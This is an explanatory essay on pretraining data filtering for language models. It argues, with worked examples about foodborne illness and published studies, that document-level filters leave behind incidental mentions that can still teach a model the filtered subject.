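# Documents About a Subject and Passing Mentions of It: What a Language Model Learns After Filtering

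## What a document filter removes and what it leaves

Pretraining data filtering removes text on chosen subjects from the corpus that gives a language model its general knowledge. Developers do this before training so that the model does not learn a target subject, such as how to make a biological weapon. The more common safeguard is to train a finished model to refuse certain requests, but users have found many ways around such refusals. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the open research group's summary of its own filtering study, argues for acting earlier because a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomb-maker even if it never refuses.

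### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training. The training program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model in order. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as a forecast of what comes next. The program then compares the forecast with the token that really follows and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the forecast was:

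loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss over the corpus as low as possible.

Suppose the text runs "undercooked chicken often carries" and the next word is "salmonella" (a single token, for simplicity). A model with no knowledge of food poisoning spreads its probability over thousands of nouns, so its loss is high. The program computes the gradient, which gives, for each of the model's parameters, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then makes a gradient update, moving all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Afterward, the model gives "salmonella" a slightly higher probability in that place and usually in similar places, which is how it learns facts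 as a by-product of learning to predict text.

The calculation doesn't depend on what the page as a whole is about, so a sentence on salmonella produces loss and gradient in a restaurant review just as it does in a medical textbook. But a single sentence is a tiny part of any one update. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the full paper behind EleutherAI's summary, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 410 million web documents. Each update averaged the gradient over 4.19 million tokens, of which a 25-token sentence makes up about one part in 170,000. The main stage of training had about 119,000 updates.

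### How a filter judges a document

A document filter scores each document by how much it concerns the target subject, then removes every document that scores above a threshold and keeps the rest in full. The score usually comes from a list of keywords or from a classifier, a smaller model that has learned from labelled examples to estimate the probability that a document belongs to the unwanted class. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried both at the AI developer Anthropic to filter out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The scorer that needed the least compute measured how densely a document used names from a list of dangerous agents and similar items. They settled on a classifier.

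O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents with a list of terms, followed by a classifier. They had a language model extract terms from about 15,000 papers on biology relevant to weapons, then pruned the list to 6,178 terms, including names of viruses, cell lines and laboratory methods. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, over 90% of the corpus, stayed without further review. In the last stage of training some of their models, a classifier reviewed the remaining documents and removed any with a passage that scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers set this very low threshold because they deliberately erred towards removing too much.

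A filter's recall is the share of documents on the target subject that it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that are on the target subject. Lowering the threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% on a labelled test set in which more than a third of the documents were on the target subject. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure either figure on the training corpus, where the subject is much rarer, because labelling so much text is hard. They did look at samples of the removed documents, which included an encyclopedia page on a college basketball tournament that the Covid-19 pandemic had cut short and a news item on oil prices during the pandemic.

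Developers commonly filter their training data, but outsiders can seldom inspect the filtering. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight kinds of filtering strategy, including word lists, classifiers and blacklists of web addresses. Most of the developers had not released the scripts needed to repeat the filtering. The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions filters for sexual content and personal data but gives no thresholds or error rates for them. It leaves detection of individual harms to future training runs.

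### A page that passes correctly

Suppose the target subject is foodborne illness, and one document is a 900-word page on hydroponic farming, which means growing plants in nutrient solution without soil. The page covers pumps, lamps, acidity and the price of lettuce. One sentence reads: "Lettuce grown this way seldom picks up salmonella, which reaches field crops in manure and gives people fever and diarrhoea for several days."

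A filter that removes pages with at least two listed terms keeps this page, because "salmonella" is the only listed term on it. A classifier might score the page 0.04, below a removal threshold of 0.5, and so keep it too. A person would correctly say that the page isn't about foodborne illness. The sentence about salmonella therefore goes into training with the text about lamps and pumps. It links salmonella to manure, crops, fever and a duration, and the model's loss falls if its parameters come to reflect those links.

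The sentence is an incidental mention, a reference to the target subject inside a document about something else. A filter with perfect precision and recall would leave it in place, because both measures count documents and this document is correctly classified. A better classifier does not help if its task is still to identify what the page is about. The developer can lower the threshold until pages like this one are removed too, much as the basketball page was, but that discards 900 words on farming to remove about 25 on illness. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, make this objection to document filters in general and propose token filtering, which removes or ignores only the offending words. Their paper reproduces a similar real page, an article on a hydroponic grower that mentions E. coli and salmonella in fresh vegetables.

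### Documents the filter misses

Mentions are easy to confuse with missed documents, or false negatives, which also remain after filtering. Suppose the corpus also contains a long blog post about a family's week of food poisoning. It describes the cause, the course of the illness and the doctor's advice, but in slang that matches nothing on the keyword list, so the filter lets it through. This is an error because the whole post is about the target subject, and a longer list or a better classifier could correct it.

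*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a study that tried to keep models from learning medicine, separates medical documents that classifier errors leave available for ordinary training from medical passages in documents that the filter keeps. Glarou and Jaggi look to token filtering to deal with the passages. Rathi and Radford worry that very large models might pick up a dangerous ability from the few samples that get past a filter, but this is a conjecture about models larger than any they trained.

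Either the documents a filter misses or the passing mentions it leaves could make up more of the remaining text about a subject. If a corpus has 100,000 documents on the subject, a filter with 98% recall misses 2,000 of them. At roughly 1,200 tokens each, the average length in the *Deep Ignorance* corpus, those documents contain about 2.4 million tokens, as much text as about 96,000 mentions of 25 tokens each. The missed documents could easily outweigh the mentions for a rare subject, and the reverse could hold for a common one. Because the model trains on both, we can't tell from its test score alone where its knowledge of the subject came from.

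### How researchers test a filter

The standard method is to train two otherwise identical models, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus, and give both the same test. EleutherAI kept the number of parameters and all the training settings the same, so any difference in what the models know must come from the filtering, apart from chance variation between training runs.

Both models also need to train on the same amount of text, or the filtered model would be worse simply because it trained on less. Chen and colleagues built their filtered corpus from a larger initial pool, so that both models trained on the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models a second time on part of the remaining text, until they reached the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered one. Because of this repetition, the filtered models train on the surviving mentions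 slightly more often than the unfiltered model does.

Researchers use multiple-choice questions on the target subject, or measure the loss on specialist text that neither model was trained on. They run the same tests on neighbouring subjects, since a filter that ruined the model's general knowledge of biology would be of little use. Chen and colleagues report that filtering at one threshold lowered accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The other two thirds could come from documents the filter missed, passing mentions, or reasoning from general chemistry and biology. Some of it may come from clues in the answer options rather than knowledge of weapons. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology part of the same question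 set, and they discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

Training the models is also the only dependable way to check the filter. The classifier that did best on Chen and colleagues' labelled documents was a large model given written instructions. Adding it as a second step after their usual classifier slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. They suspect that their labelled documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real training text.

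A matched comparison measures only what the removed documents contributed, because both models trained on the remaining text. Measuring what the passing mentions in that text contributed requires another model, trained on a corpus without them, and far fewer studies include one.

### The argument for removing documents

Anyone who expects document filtering to keep a model ignorant is relying on an argument with three premises, whether or not they spell it out:

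1. Documents about a subject carry nearly all the information on it.
2. The mentions that stay in other documents are too thin and too rare to add up.
3. What the remaining text does not state cannot be inferred from it.

Conclusion: removing the documents keeps the model ignorant of the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues, who filter training data, give the first premise some support. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge "arises only from a small subset of training documents", unlike tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost any text. This seems right for a laboratory protocol, but less clearly so for the kind of information on the hydroponics page, since much cooking advice implies that raw chicken can make people ill.

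Even if the first premise is true, the second does not follow, because the first is about a proportion and the second is about an amount. Mentions might hold only 1% of the information on a subject and still be enough to teach it, if the subject is common and the information is repetitive, because a model learns less from the thousandth statement of a fact than from the first few. The second premise is supported by the fact that each sentence makes up only a small share of an update. However, Rathi and Radford take earlier work on language models to suggest that they can acquire abilities from short runs of tokens inside documents about other subjects, which is evidence against the premise.

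Rathi and Radford also give a reason to doubt the third premise. Their classifier is designed to identify text that contains medical knowledge, but they acknowledge that some text improves a model's medical ability without containing any. A filter based on subject is not designed to remove such text. Glarou and Jaggi say that a model can still learn about the target subject even under sophisticated data selection, so they add a second defence on top of filtering.

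How much the second and third premises matter depends on the subject. A method for altering viruses will seldom come up on pages about farming or sport, but human beings come up on nearly every page and AI on a growing number. If a developer deleted every document about either subject to limit what a model knew about it, the model could still learn a great deal from passing mentions in other documents.

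## Dedicated documents, incidental mentions and implicit evidence

The case for document filtering starts from the premise that documents about a subject contain nearly all the information on it. Testing this premise requires deciding which documents are about the subject and then measuring how much information on it the others contain.

### Measuring how much of a document is on the subject

Any count of mentions depends on a list of what belongs to the target subject. Rathi and Radford, whose target was medicine, included symptoms, treatments, medical devices and human physiology, but left out public health, pregnancy and everyday talk about parts of the body. Under their list, a sentence on treating salmonella is medical, but a sentence on how many cases a city recorded last year isn't. Another developer could reasonably use a different list, and would then find a different number of mentions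 in the same corpus.

Given a list, call a token relevant if it belongs to a clause that refers to something on the list, whether by name, by description or with a pronoun. The whole clause counts because a name alone carries little information. Rathi and Radford likewise wanted their labels to cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. A document's share is then

share = relevant tokens in the document ÷ all tokens in the document

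and the definitions follow from it:

- A dedicated document has a share at or above a chosen cut-off.
- An incidental mention is an unbroken run of relevant tokens in a document whose share is below the cut-off.
- Implicit evidence is text with no relevant tokens that would still help a careful reader answer questions about the subject.

Suppose again that the subject is foodborne illness. The blog post about a family's week of food poisoning has a share of relevant text near 100%. The hydroponics page has about 25 relevant words in 900, a share under 3%. A recipe that tells the cook to scrub the board between the raw chicken and the salad has a share of zero, but a reader could infer from it that raw chicken leaves something harmful behind. Such implicit evidence can appear in any document, including one that also mentions the subject explicitly, and a count of relevant tokens never includes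 it.

Libraries offer a precedent for a 20% cut-off. The Library of Congress' *Assigning and Constructing Subject Headings H 180* (2015) limits subject headings to topics that make up at least 20% of a work. Syracuse University's *Subject Heading*, a guide for cataloguers, repeats the rule and adds that the Library of Congress assigns no more than ten headings to a work. Ten topics can each fill 20% of a book only if they overlap. Tokens relevant to different subjects can overlap in the same way, since a sentence about salmonella in hens concerns both illness and poultry.

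### What the cut-off hides

A share doesn't measure how much text a document has on a subject. A 60,000-word cookbook with a 4,000-word chapter on food poisoning has a share under 7%, so the whole chapter counts as an incidental mention. A 30-word egg box label with an eight-word salmonella warning counts as a dedicated document, even though a model would learn more from the chapter. This matters little for most web pages because they are short, but anyone measuring a corpus of books should probably split them into chapters first.

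Mentions of similar length can also convey very different amounts of information. A reader can learn from "He missed the final with salmonella" that salmonella can keep an athlete from competing. "Salmonella survives freezing but not thorough cooking" is only one word longer but states two general facts that a cook could use.

Passing mentions also differ in how much their wording varies. Ten thousand menus might carry the same warning about undercooked eggs, while ten thousand travel diaries each describe a different bad meal. Even if both sets contain the same number of relevant tokens, the diaries hold more information because they put the subject in many settings, whereas the menus repeat one sentence. Repetition does, however, affect how firmly a model learns that sentence.

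### Other ways of drawing the line

Researchers in language processing call a version of this problem entity salience. An entity is anything a text refers to, such as a person, a company or a bacterium. Bhowmik, Ponza and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Contextual Information for Effective Entity Salience Detection*, define an entity's salience as how central it is to a text. They distinguish salience from relevance, which depends on what a reader is looking for, and from importance, which an entity has regardless of the document. Salmonella is important, and relevant to a worried parent, but it isn't salient on the hydroponics page.

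*Expect the Unexpected?* (2026) lists several ways of identifying salient entities, including direct human judgement, clicks from web searches, Wikipedia's links and categories, and summaries. In *A New Entity Salience Task with Millions of Training Examples*, Dunietz and Gillick (2014) labelled entities in news articles automatically by checking which ones also appeared in the abstract. For *GUMsley*, Lin and Zeldes (2024) used trained annotators to compare 213 English documents in 12 genres with human-written summaries. Only 7.26% of the entities appeared in the summaries, or about 10 of the 140 in an average document. The share ranged from 3.13% for academic papers to 11.42% for video blogs. When two annotators labelled the same document, they almost always agreed, because they only had to check whether the summary mentioned an entity, not judge its importance.

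By this standard, a typical document mentions about 13 things in passing for every one it is mainly about. Incidental mentions are therefore very common, but this doesn't show that they contain most of the information about any one thing, since each may be only a few words long.

A yes-or-no label also can't show how salient an entity is. *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) scores each entity from 0 to 5 by how many of five summaries of the document mention it. If only one summary of the hydroponics page mentioned salmonella, to note that the lettuce seldom carries it, salmonella would score 1.

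The line between salient entities and passing mentions depends a good deal on the labelling method. Bhowmik and colleagues compared four labelled collections of news. In the two from the New York Times archive, 14% of entities were salient when the labels came from abstracts and 39% when people assigned them. In the two from Wikinews, human labels gave the lower figure, 10% against 27% for labels based on article categories. The collections also differed in how their entities were selected, so the labelling method may not explain the whole gap.

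Simple counts are a poor guide to salience. Bhowmik and colleagues tested a rule that labels an entity salient if the text mentions it more often than a set threshold. Even with the best threshold for each collection, the rule had a precision and a recall of about 53% on the larger New York Times collection, and a precision of 13.5% on the human-labelled Wikinews articles. *Document Filtering for Long-tail Entities* (2016) uses related counts, such as an entity's share of all the entity mentions in a document, but only as some of a classifier's inputs. Token share is similar to these measures and will often differ from a reader's judgement of what a page is about. This is acceptable for measuring what a filter leaves behind, because a model trains on the tokens whether or not a reader would consider them central.

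The TREC retrieval tests, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs to compare search systems, use a much looser standard. According to NIST's *Data* (2000), assessors imagine writing a report on a topic and judge a document relevant if they would use any piece of it, however small. *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation* (2002) puts the minimum at one sentence. The hydroponics page would therefore count as relevant to a search on how salmonella reaches vegetables. NIST's *Main Web Relevance Judgments* reports that assessors in one web test separated highly relevant pages from relevant ones, but the official scores did not reflect the difference.

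*Liberal relevance criteria of TREC* (Sormunen, 2002) reports a project in which assessors rejudged documents for 38 TREC topics on a four-point relevance scale. About half of the documents that had counted as relevant were only marginally so, meaning they contained little information on the topic. The proportion may well be higher in ordinary text, because the assessors worked from documents that search systems had retrieved.

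Wikipedia's notability guideline, which editors use to decide whether a subject may have its own article, requires "significant coverage" in independent sources, because editors can't write a whole article from a few sentences. Such coverage treats the subject directly and in detail, though the subject needn't be the source's main topic. The guideline doesn't specify what percentage of a source must be about the subject. A book-length history of IBM counts as significant coverage of the company. A newspaper article on Bill Clinton that names his high-school jazz band, Three Blind Mice, contains only a trivial mention of the band.

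| Rule | What decides | Does the hydroponics page count as covering foodborne illness? |
|---|---|---|
| Library of Congress | The topic fills at least 20% of the work | No, it fills under 3% |
| Lin and Zeldes | A human summary mentions it | Almost certainly not |
| NIST | Any piece would be useful in a report on the topic | Yes |
| Wikipedia's notability guideline | The coverage is direct and detailed | No, it is one sentence |

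Wikipedia's rule comes closest to what matters for a filter because it judges a passage by what someone could learn from it, so the cookbook chapter counts and the egg label doesn't. But the rule also excludes routine news reports of an event, even when there are a great many. A language model trains on all those reports together, and they may be more informative in bulk than they are singly.

### Hard cases

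The sentence about salmonella is easy to classify because the word has one meaning and few synonyms. The definitions are harder to apply to text about people and their minds.

A recipe might say "my grandmother believed that beans cook faster without salt". The recipe is about cooking, but the clause refers to a person and her belief, so it is an incidental mention of both humans and minds. "Believed" also suggests that she may have been wrong. A measure based on entities as Lin and Zeldes define them would count the grandmother but not her believing, because they count a verb as referring to something only if a noun or pronoun elsewhere refers to the same thing.

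A maths problem in which Alice has five apples and gives two to Bob mentions humans. Alice and Bob are invented, but they should still count because a reader can learn about people from fiction. The problem describes no mental state, so it offers at most implicit evidence about minds. If Alice wanted to give Bob two apples, the problem would mention minds as well.

A school register that lists only 200 names has a share of 100% for the subject of humans, which makes it a dedicated document, though it contains almost no information about the people listed beyond their names. A filter for text about humans should remove it, but its tokens should count less than a biography's in an estimate of how much information the filter removed.

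A denial counts as a mention too. "This chatbot has no feelings" mentions both AI and feelings, as the opposite claim would, whether or not it is true. A denial can also be informative. For example, if a grower advertises lettuce without salmonella, readers have some reason to suspect that other lettuce has it.

A single line of code can contain more than one kind of evidence. Suppose a program waits 30 seconds before it shows an error, and the programmer's comment beside the number reads "people give up after half a minute". The comment mentions humans and their patience. The number doesn't mention anyone, but it is implicit evidence because the programmer chose it to suit human patience, and it would remain if the comment were deleted.

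Finally, a table of tide times may have no link to humans except that a person wrote it. The table doesn't refer to its author, so it is neither a dedicated document about humans nor a mention of them. If authorship counted as reference, every page written by a person would be a dedicated document about humans, and the categories would be useless. The table may still be implicit evidence about the mind that produced it, as any writing may be.

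### What a perfect filter leaves

A filter that correctly removes every document dedicated to a subject can still leave much of the text about it. Consider a hypothetical corpus of a million documents, each 1,200 tokens long. 5,000 of them are dedicated to the subject and contain 600 relevant tokens each, or 3 million in total. Another 100,000 documents each contain one 20-token mention, which adds 2 million. If the filter removes all the dedicated documents and nothing else, 2 million of the original 5 million relevant tokens remain, or 40%.

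The 40% depends on how many mentions there are for each dedicated document. If that number is k, then

fraction of relevant tokens left = 20k ÷ (600 + 20k)

Here k is 20. With one mention per dedicated document, the filter would leave about 3%, and with 100 it would leave 77%. The premise that dedicated documents carry nearly everything, taken as a claim about amounts of text, is therefore true with one mention per dedicated document and false with 100.

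Rathi and Radford's measurements give a rough estimate that a document filter would leave at least 17% of the medical text in their corpus of web pages selected for educational value. The estimate assumes that all documents are equally long. About 23% of the documents had no medical tokens, 40% had a small amount, and 37% were more than 10% medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and about half the tokens in those were medical, so the flagged documents in every 100 would hold nine documents' worth of medical text. At least 19 of the unflagged documents would be more than 10% medical, and together they would hold at least 1.9 documents' worth, or 17% of the combined total. Including the documents with only a little medical text would raise that share.

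This estimate combines figures from two different labelling methods. Some of the unflagged pages would also count as dedicated documents under a 20% cut-off, so part of the 17% is missed dedicated documents rather than mentions.

### Why 40% of the text is not 40% of the knowledge

Suppose there are 1,000 facts about the subject in the invented corpus. The dedicated documents contain all of them, and each mention contains one. People who mention a subject in passing tend to repeat well-known facts, so assume that 90,000 of the mentions repeat the same 20, such as that raw chicken can make you ill. The other 10,000 mentions are spread over 180 less familiar facts. The filtered corpus contains 200 of the 1,000 facts, or 20%, although it keeps 40% of the relevant tokens. Each of the 20 most common facts appears 4,500 times on average, far more often than a reader would need.

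A test could give yet another figure, depending on which facts its questions covered. If 70 of its 100 questions were about the 20 common facts, a model trained on the filtered corpus might answer at least 70 correctly, and the filter would seem to have had very little effect. If every question were about the 800 facts stated only in the dedicated documents, the same model would have to infer the answers or guess.

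Mentions also seldom explain anything. Cooked rice left out overnight can cause food poisoning because bacterial spores survive the boiling, grow in the warm rice and produce a toxin that reheating doesn't destroy. A newspaper columnist writing about leftovers is more likely to say "don't reheat old rice" than to explain each of these steps.

Rathi and Radford print their largest models' answers to five randomly chosen health questions. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model named the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum* and the toxin it produces in contaminated food. The model trained on document-filtered text listed salmonella, E. coli, listeria and toxins from fungi, which are related to food poisoning but don't cause botulism. Asked whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected, the filtered model described a shortage of insulin instead. It did name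 chemotherapy, radiation and surgery as treatments for lung cancer, all of which people often mention in other contexts.

One would expect this pattern if brief mentions had taught the model common associations but not the explanations behind them. But five answers from a small model are weak evidence, and documents that the classifier missed could have had the same effect.

### Where the first premise is plausible

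The premise is most plausible for subjects that few people have reason to mention when writing about something else, and whose useful content is in long, step-by-step explanations. The synthesis of a nerve agent is a good example. A historian of the Cold War may name the agent and describe what it does to people, but is unlikely to give the reaction steps. Even many such mentions would teach a model little about how to make the agent.

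Detailed microbiology of foodborne illness is mostly in dedicated documents, while practical facts about chicken, eggs and handwashing appear in all sorts of documents. Removing the dedicated documents could plausibly keep a model from learning how a particular toxin forms, but not from learning that bad chicken makes people ill.

The premise is least plausible for people and their minds. Psychology textbooks may hold most of the theory, but writers on any subject have reason to mention that people want things, forget things and hold mistaken beliefs. These facts are among the most useful for predicting what people will do, so a developer who removed the textbooks would still leave in the part of the subject that matters most in everyday life.

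## How brief mentions add up during training

The second premise behind document filtering is that the mentions left in other documents are too brief and too rare to add up. Testing this premise requires measuring how much a model learns from one exposure, meaning one time it is trained on a given piece of information, and how much of that it retains until the next exposure.

### What one exposure does

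In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open language model whose developers publish its training data. They added 120 passages that GPT-4 had written about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that the facts couldn't have appeared in the earlier training data. They inserted a third of the passages once, a third ten times in the same words, and a third ten times in different words, with 100 training updates between insertions.

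After each update, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the final words of test sentences. Some of these sentences came straight from the passages, some paraphrased them, and others required the model to combine several sentences from a passage.

The probability of the right ending rose within a few updates of each insertion, then fell as the model trained on other text. The next insertion raised it again before the earlier gain had disappeared, so the gains accumulated. They were largest for copied sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for sentences that combined facts. The first exposure to a passage helped most, and each later one helped by about the same smaller amount. Models that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than models that had trained on 170 billion.

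Forgetting was fast at first and then slow. As a rough rule, the 7-billion-parameter model lost a fixed share of its gain with every tenfold increase in the number of updates since the last insertion:

share of the gain lost between updates t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂ ÷ t₁)

The model usually lost about a fifth of what it had gained from an inserted passage between the 10th and the 100th update after the insertion, and another fifth of that gain between the 100th and the 1,000th. Passages repeated verbatim produced larger gains than reworded ones, but the model also forgot them faster, and by the end of the experiment it was at a similar level with both.

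These passages were all dedicated text, each with about 20 sentences on a single subject that it named repeatedly. One exposure therefore gave the model much more about its subject than a sentence about salmonella on a page about lettuce would. Chang and colleagues did not test lone sentences. A brief mention should work by the same process, since every token produces its own loss and gradient, but the gain may be smaller.

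### When the gains accumulate

An invented example shows why the interval between mentions matters. Suppose a model gives "salmonella" a probability of 0.1% in a sentence about a bad meal, a loss of 6.9. One mention elsewhere lowers that loss by 0.5, multiplying the probability by 1.65. The gain then shrinks by a quarter of its original size with each tenfold increase in the number of updates since the mention, so three quarters of it remains after 10 updates, half after 100, a quarter after 1,000 and none after 10,000.

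If each gain fades separately and the mentions come at regular intervals, what remains of the earlier gains eventually adds up to a steady total. The table gives that total just before the next mention, for a run of 119,000 updates like the main stage of training in *Deep Ignorance*.

| Updates between mentions | Mentions in the whole run | Total reduction in loss | Probability of "salmonella" |
|---|---|---|---|
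| 10,000 | 12 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 119 | 0.4 | 0.15% |
| 100 | 1,190 | 5.3 | 19% |
| 50 | 2,380 | Nearly all of the 6.9 | Close to 100% |

When a mention appears every 10,000 updates, the gain from each one disappears before the next, so training longer at the same rate would not help. When one appears every 100 updates, about a hundred earlier mentions still contribute something. Doubling that frequency takes the model from a poor guess to near certainty, because each additional reduction in loss multiplies the probability of the correct answer.

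Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest interval between exposures to a fact at which the model still keeps any gain. For the larger OLMo model after 500 billion tokens of training, they estimate the threshold at about 87 billion tokens when the exposures varied in wording and the test sentences were paraphrases. At 1,200 tokens per document, that is one document in about 73 million, and few facts that people mention in passing are that rare.

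The estimate is shaky, however, because the researchers measured forgetting over fewer than 7 billion tokens and extrapolated the curve more than tenfold. It also depends on how the developer trains the model. When the researchers cut the amount of text in each update to a sixteenth, the estimate fell to about 2.5 billion tokens.

A model does not necessarily learn a fact that passes the threshold, although Chang and colleagues suggest that such a fact will eventually become probable enough for the model to state it. In the invented example, mentions 1,000 updates apart do make the word more likely, but its probability stays at 0.15% however long training continues, because old gains fade as fast as new ones arrive.

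Mentions of a common subject come much closer together than this. In the invented corpus of a million documents, each of the 180 less familiar facts was mentioned about 56 times. At 4.19 million tokens per update, training on the whole corpus would take about 286 updates, so each of these facts would come up about once every five updates. A developer who wanted a model to stay ignorant of these facts could not rely on their being rare.

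### Thresholds in mixed text

A model can also fail to learn a fact because its limited capacity is more useful for learning other things. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed web text with short biographies of invented people, each stating five facts such as a birth city and an employer. They tested the model by giving it the start of a sentence about one of these people, and counted its completion as correct only if it matched the fact exactly.

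A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, got almost nothing right when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training text. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and then reached 80% when the share was 40%.

Longer training barely helped below these thresholds. With biographies at 20% of the text, Gu and colleagues extended the smaller model's training sixteenfold, to about 3,000 exposures per biography, but its accuracy was still near zero. The larger model's accuracy jumped to 80% after only about 100 exposures per biography. One therefore can't infer much from the number of exposures without also knowing how much other text came between them and how large the model was.

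Gu and colleagues explain the jumps by treating training as a competition for the model's limited capacity. Storing a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to how often the fact comes up. Suppose that storing one birth city would lower the total loss over a billion tokens by 10 units, while using the same capacity to predict ordinary web text slightly better would lower it by 30. The model reaches a lower loss without the birth city. A larger model has already made the most useful improvements to its predictions of web text, so the next one might lower the loss by only 8 units, and storing the birth city becomes the better use of capacity.

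From this they derive the frequency that a fact must exceed before a model of a given size will store it:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 ÷ (model size)^(1 + α)

The exponent α measures how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. It was estimated at about 0.28, which predicts that the rarity of the facts a model can learn grows as the model's size to the power of 1.28. A direct test with 10,000 biographies that appeared at different frequencies gave a power of 1.15. With a power of 1.15, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

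These biographies were also dedicated text, and the web pages around them presumably never referred to the invented people, so the experiment varies frequency but doesn't test passing mentions. Because the facts were random, nothing else in the corpus helps a model predict where an invented person was born. Text on spoiled food and other germs does help it predict sentences about salmonella, so the threshold for a real fact may be lower. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be less visible in a real dataset, where some facts are harder to learn than others, though they think each fact still has a threshold.

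One of their remedies suggests that brevity can help. They continued training a 410-million-parameter model on general text mixed with Wikipedia biographies, which they kept at 10% of the total. They condensed each person's name, birth date and occupation into a line of a few words and added these lines to the biographies. When the added lines were 10% as long as the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned 20 times as many. A short line states a fact in few tokens, so the same amount of text can repeat it more often.

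The same reasoning applies to mentions. In the earlier example, 2,000 missed documents and 96,000 mentions have the same total length. If each document states a fact once and a tenth of the mentions do, the mentions provide nearly five times as many exposures to it. But Gu and colleagues' model also trained on the full biographies, so the condensed lines were not its only source for the facts.

### Counting exposures in real corpora

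In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how often the facts behind thousands of trivia questions appear in real web text. They used software that recognises people, places and things to find every training document that contained both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, a document counted if it named both Dante and Florence.

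BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 documents contained both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. People who were given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest such documents, so those questions weren't simply harder. When fewer than five documents contained both, the number that named only the subject or only the answer did not predict accuracy. A page that only names salmonella probably teaches a model little about what salmonella does.

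Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the documents caused the accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus called C4, then trained another on C4 with some documents removed. They sampled 100 questions from each tenfold range of document counts and removed every document that contained both a question's subject and its answer. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that originally had many such documents, but hardly changed on those with few, since the first model was already bad at them. The second model trained for 30% fewer updates, which may explain a little of the drop.

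The model trained for less time because the deletions had removed about 30% of C4. It is unlikely that so many web pages were dedicated to the subjects of several hundred trivia questions, so many of the deleted documents must have been about something else. When the researchers read a sample of 300 matching documents for one question set, a third contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the rest just happened to include both names.

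This makes the experiment stricter than an ordinary document filter, which would have left the passing mentions in place. It confirms that a model learns from documents where the two names occur together, but the drop in accuracy combines the effects of losing dedicated documents and losing passing mentions. It also gives an idea of how much text a developer would lose by deleting every document that contains any trace of a few hundred common associations.

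In the more recent *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how models store relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. A model represents each name as a long list of numbers. For some relations, a single fixed calculation converts the numbers for one name into the numbers from which the model produces the related name. For example, the same calculation would work for any country and its capital. This is called a linear representation, and it suggests that the model has learned the relation as a general pattern.

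Merullo and colleagues counted how often the two names in each pair appeared in the same training sequence, the stretch of text a model processes at once. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, linear representations formed consistently for relations whose pairs had occurred together at least 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and about 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. It didn't matter how early in training the pairs reached these counts.

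A model can learn a fact from far fewer exposures than this. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, and no single calculation worked well for them. Yet the larger OLMo model named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples in the prompt. This was easier than most questions, because the examples showed that the answer should be a constellation and there are only 88 of those. The result still suggests that a few dozen exposures can be enough for a model to learn a short association.

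This count also combines the two sources. A training sequence counts once whether it comes from an encyclopedia article about the star or a sailing story that names the star and its constellation.

### Why varied wording helps

A model can store a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught them to answer questions about half of these people and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, repeated hundreds of times in training, the models could complete the training sentences almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. That figure rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order.

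To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's details from the model's internal numbers at various points in the biography. When the model had trained on one version of each biography, the classifier could barely predict the employer until the word just before it, where its accuracy rose to almost 100%. The model had linked the employer to everything earlier in the text, such as the birth date and the university, rather than to the person's name, so the link did not help it answer a question that gave only the name. When the model had trained on five varied versions, the classifier could predict the employer before any of the other details appeared.

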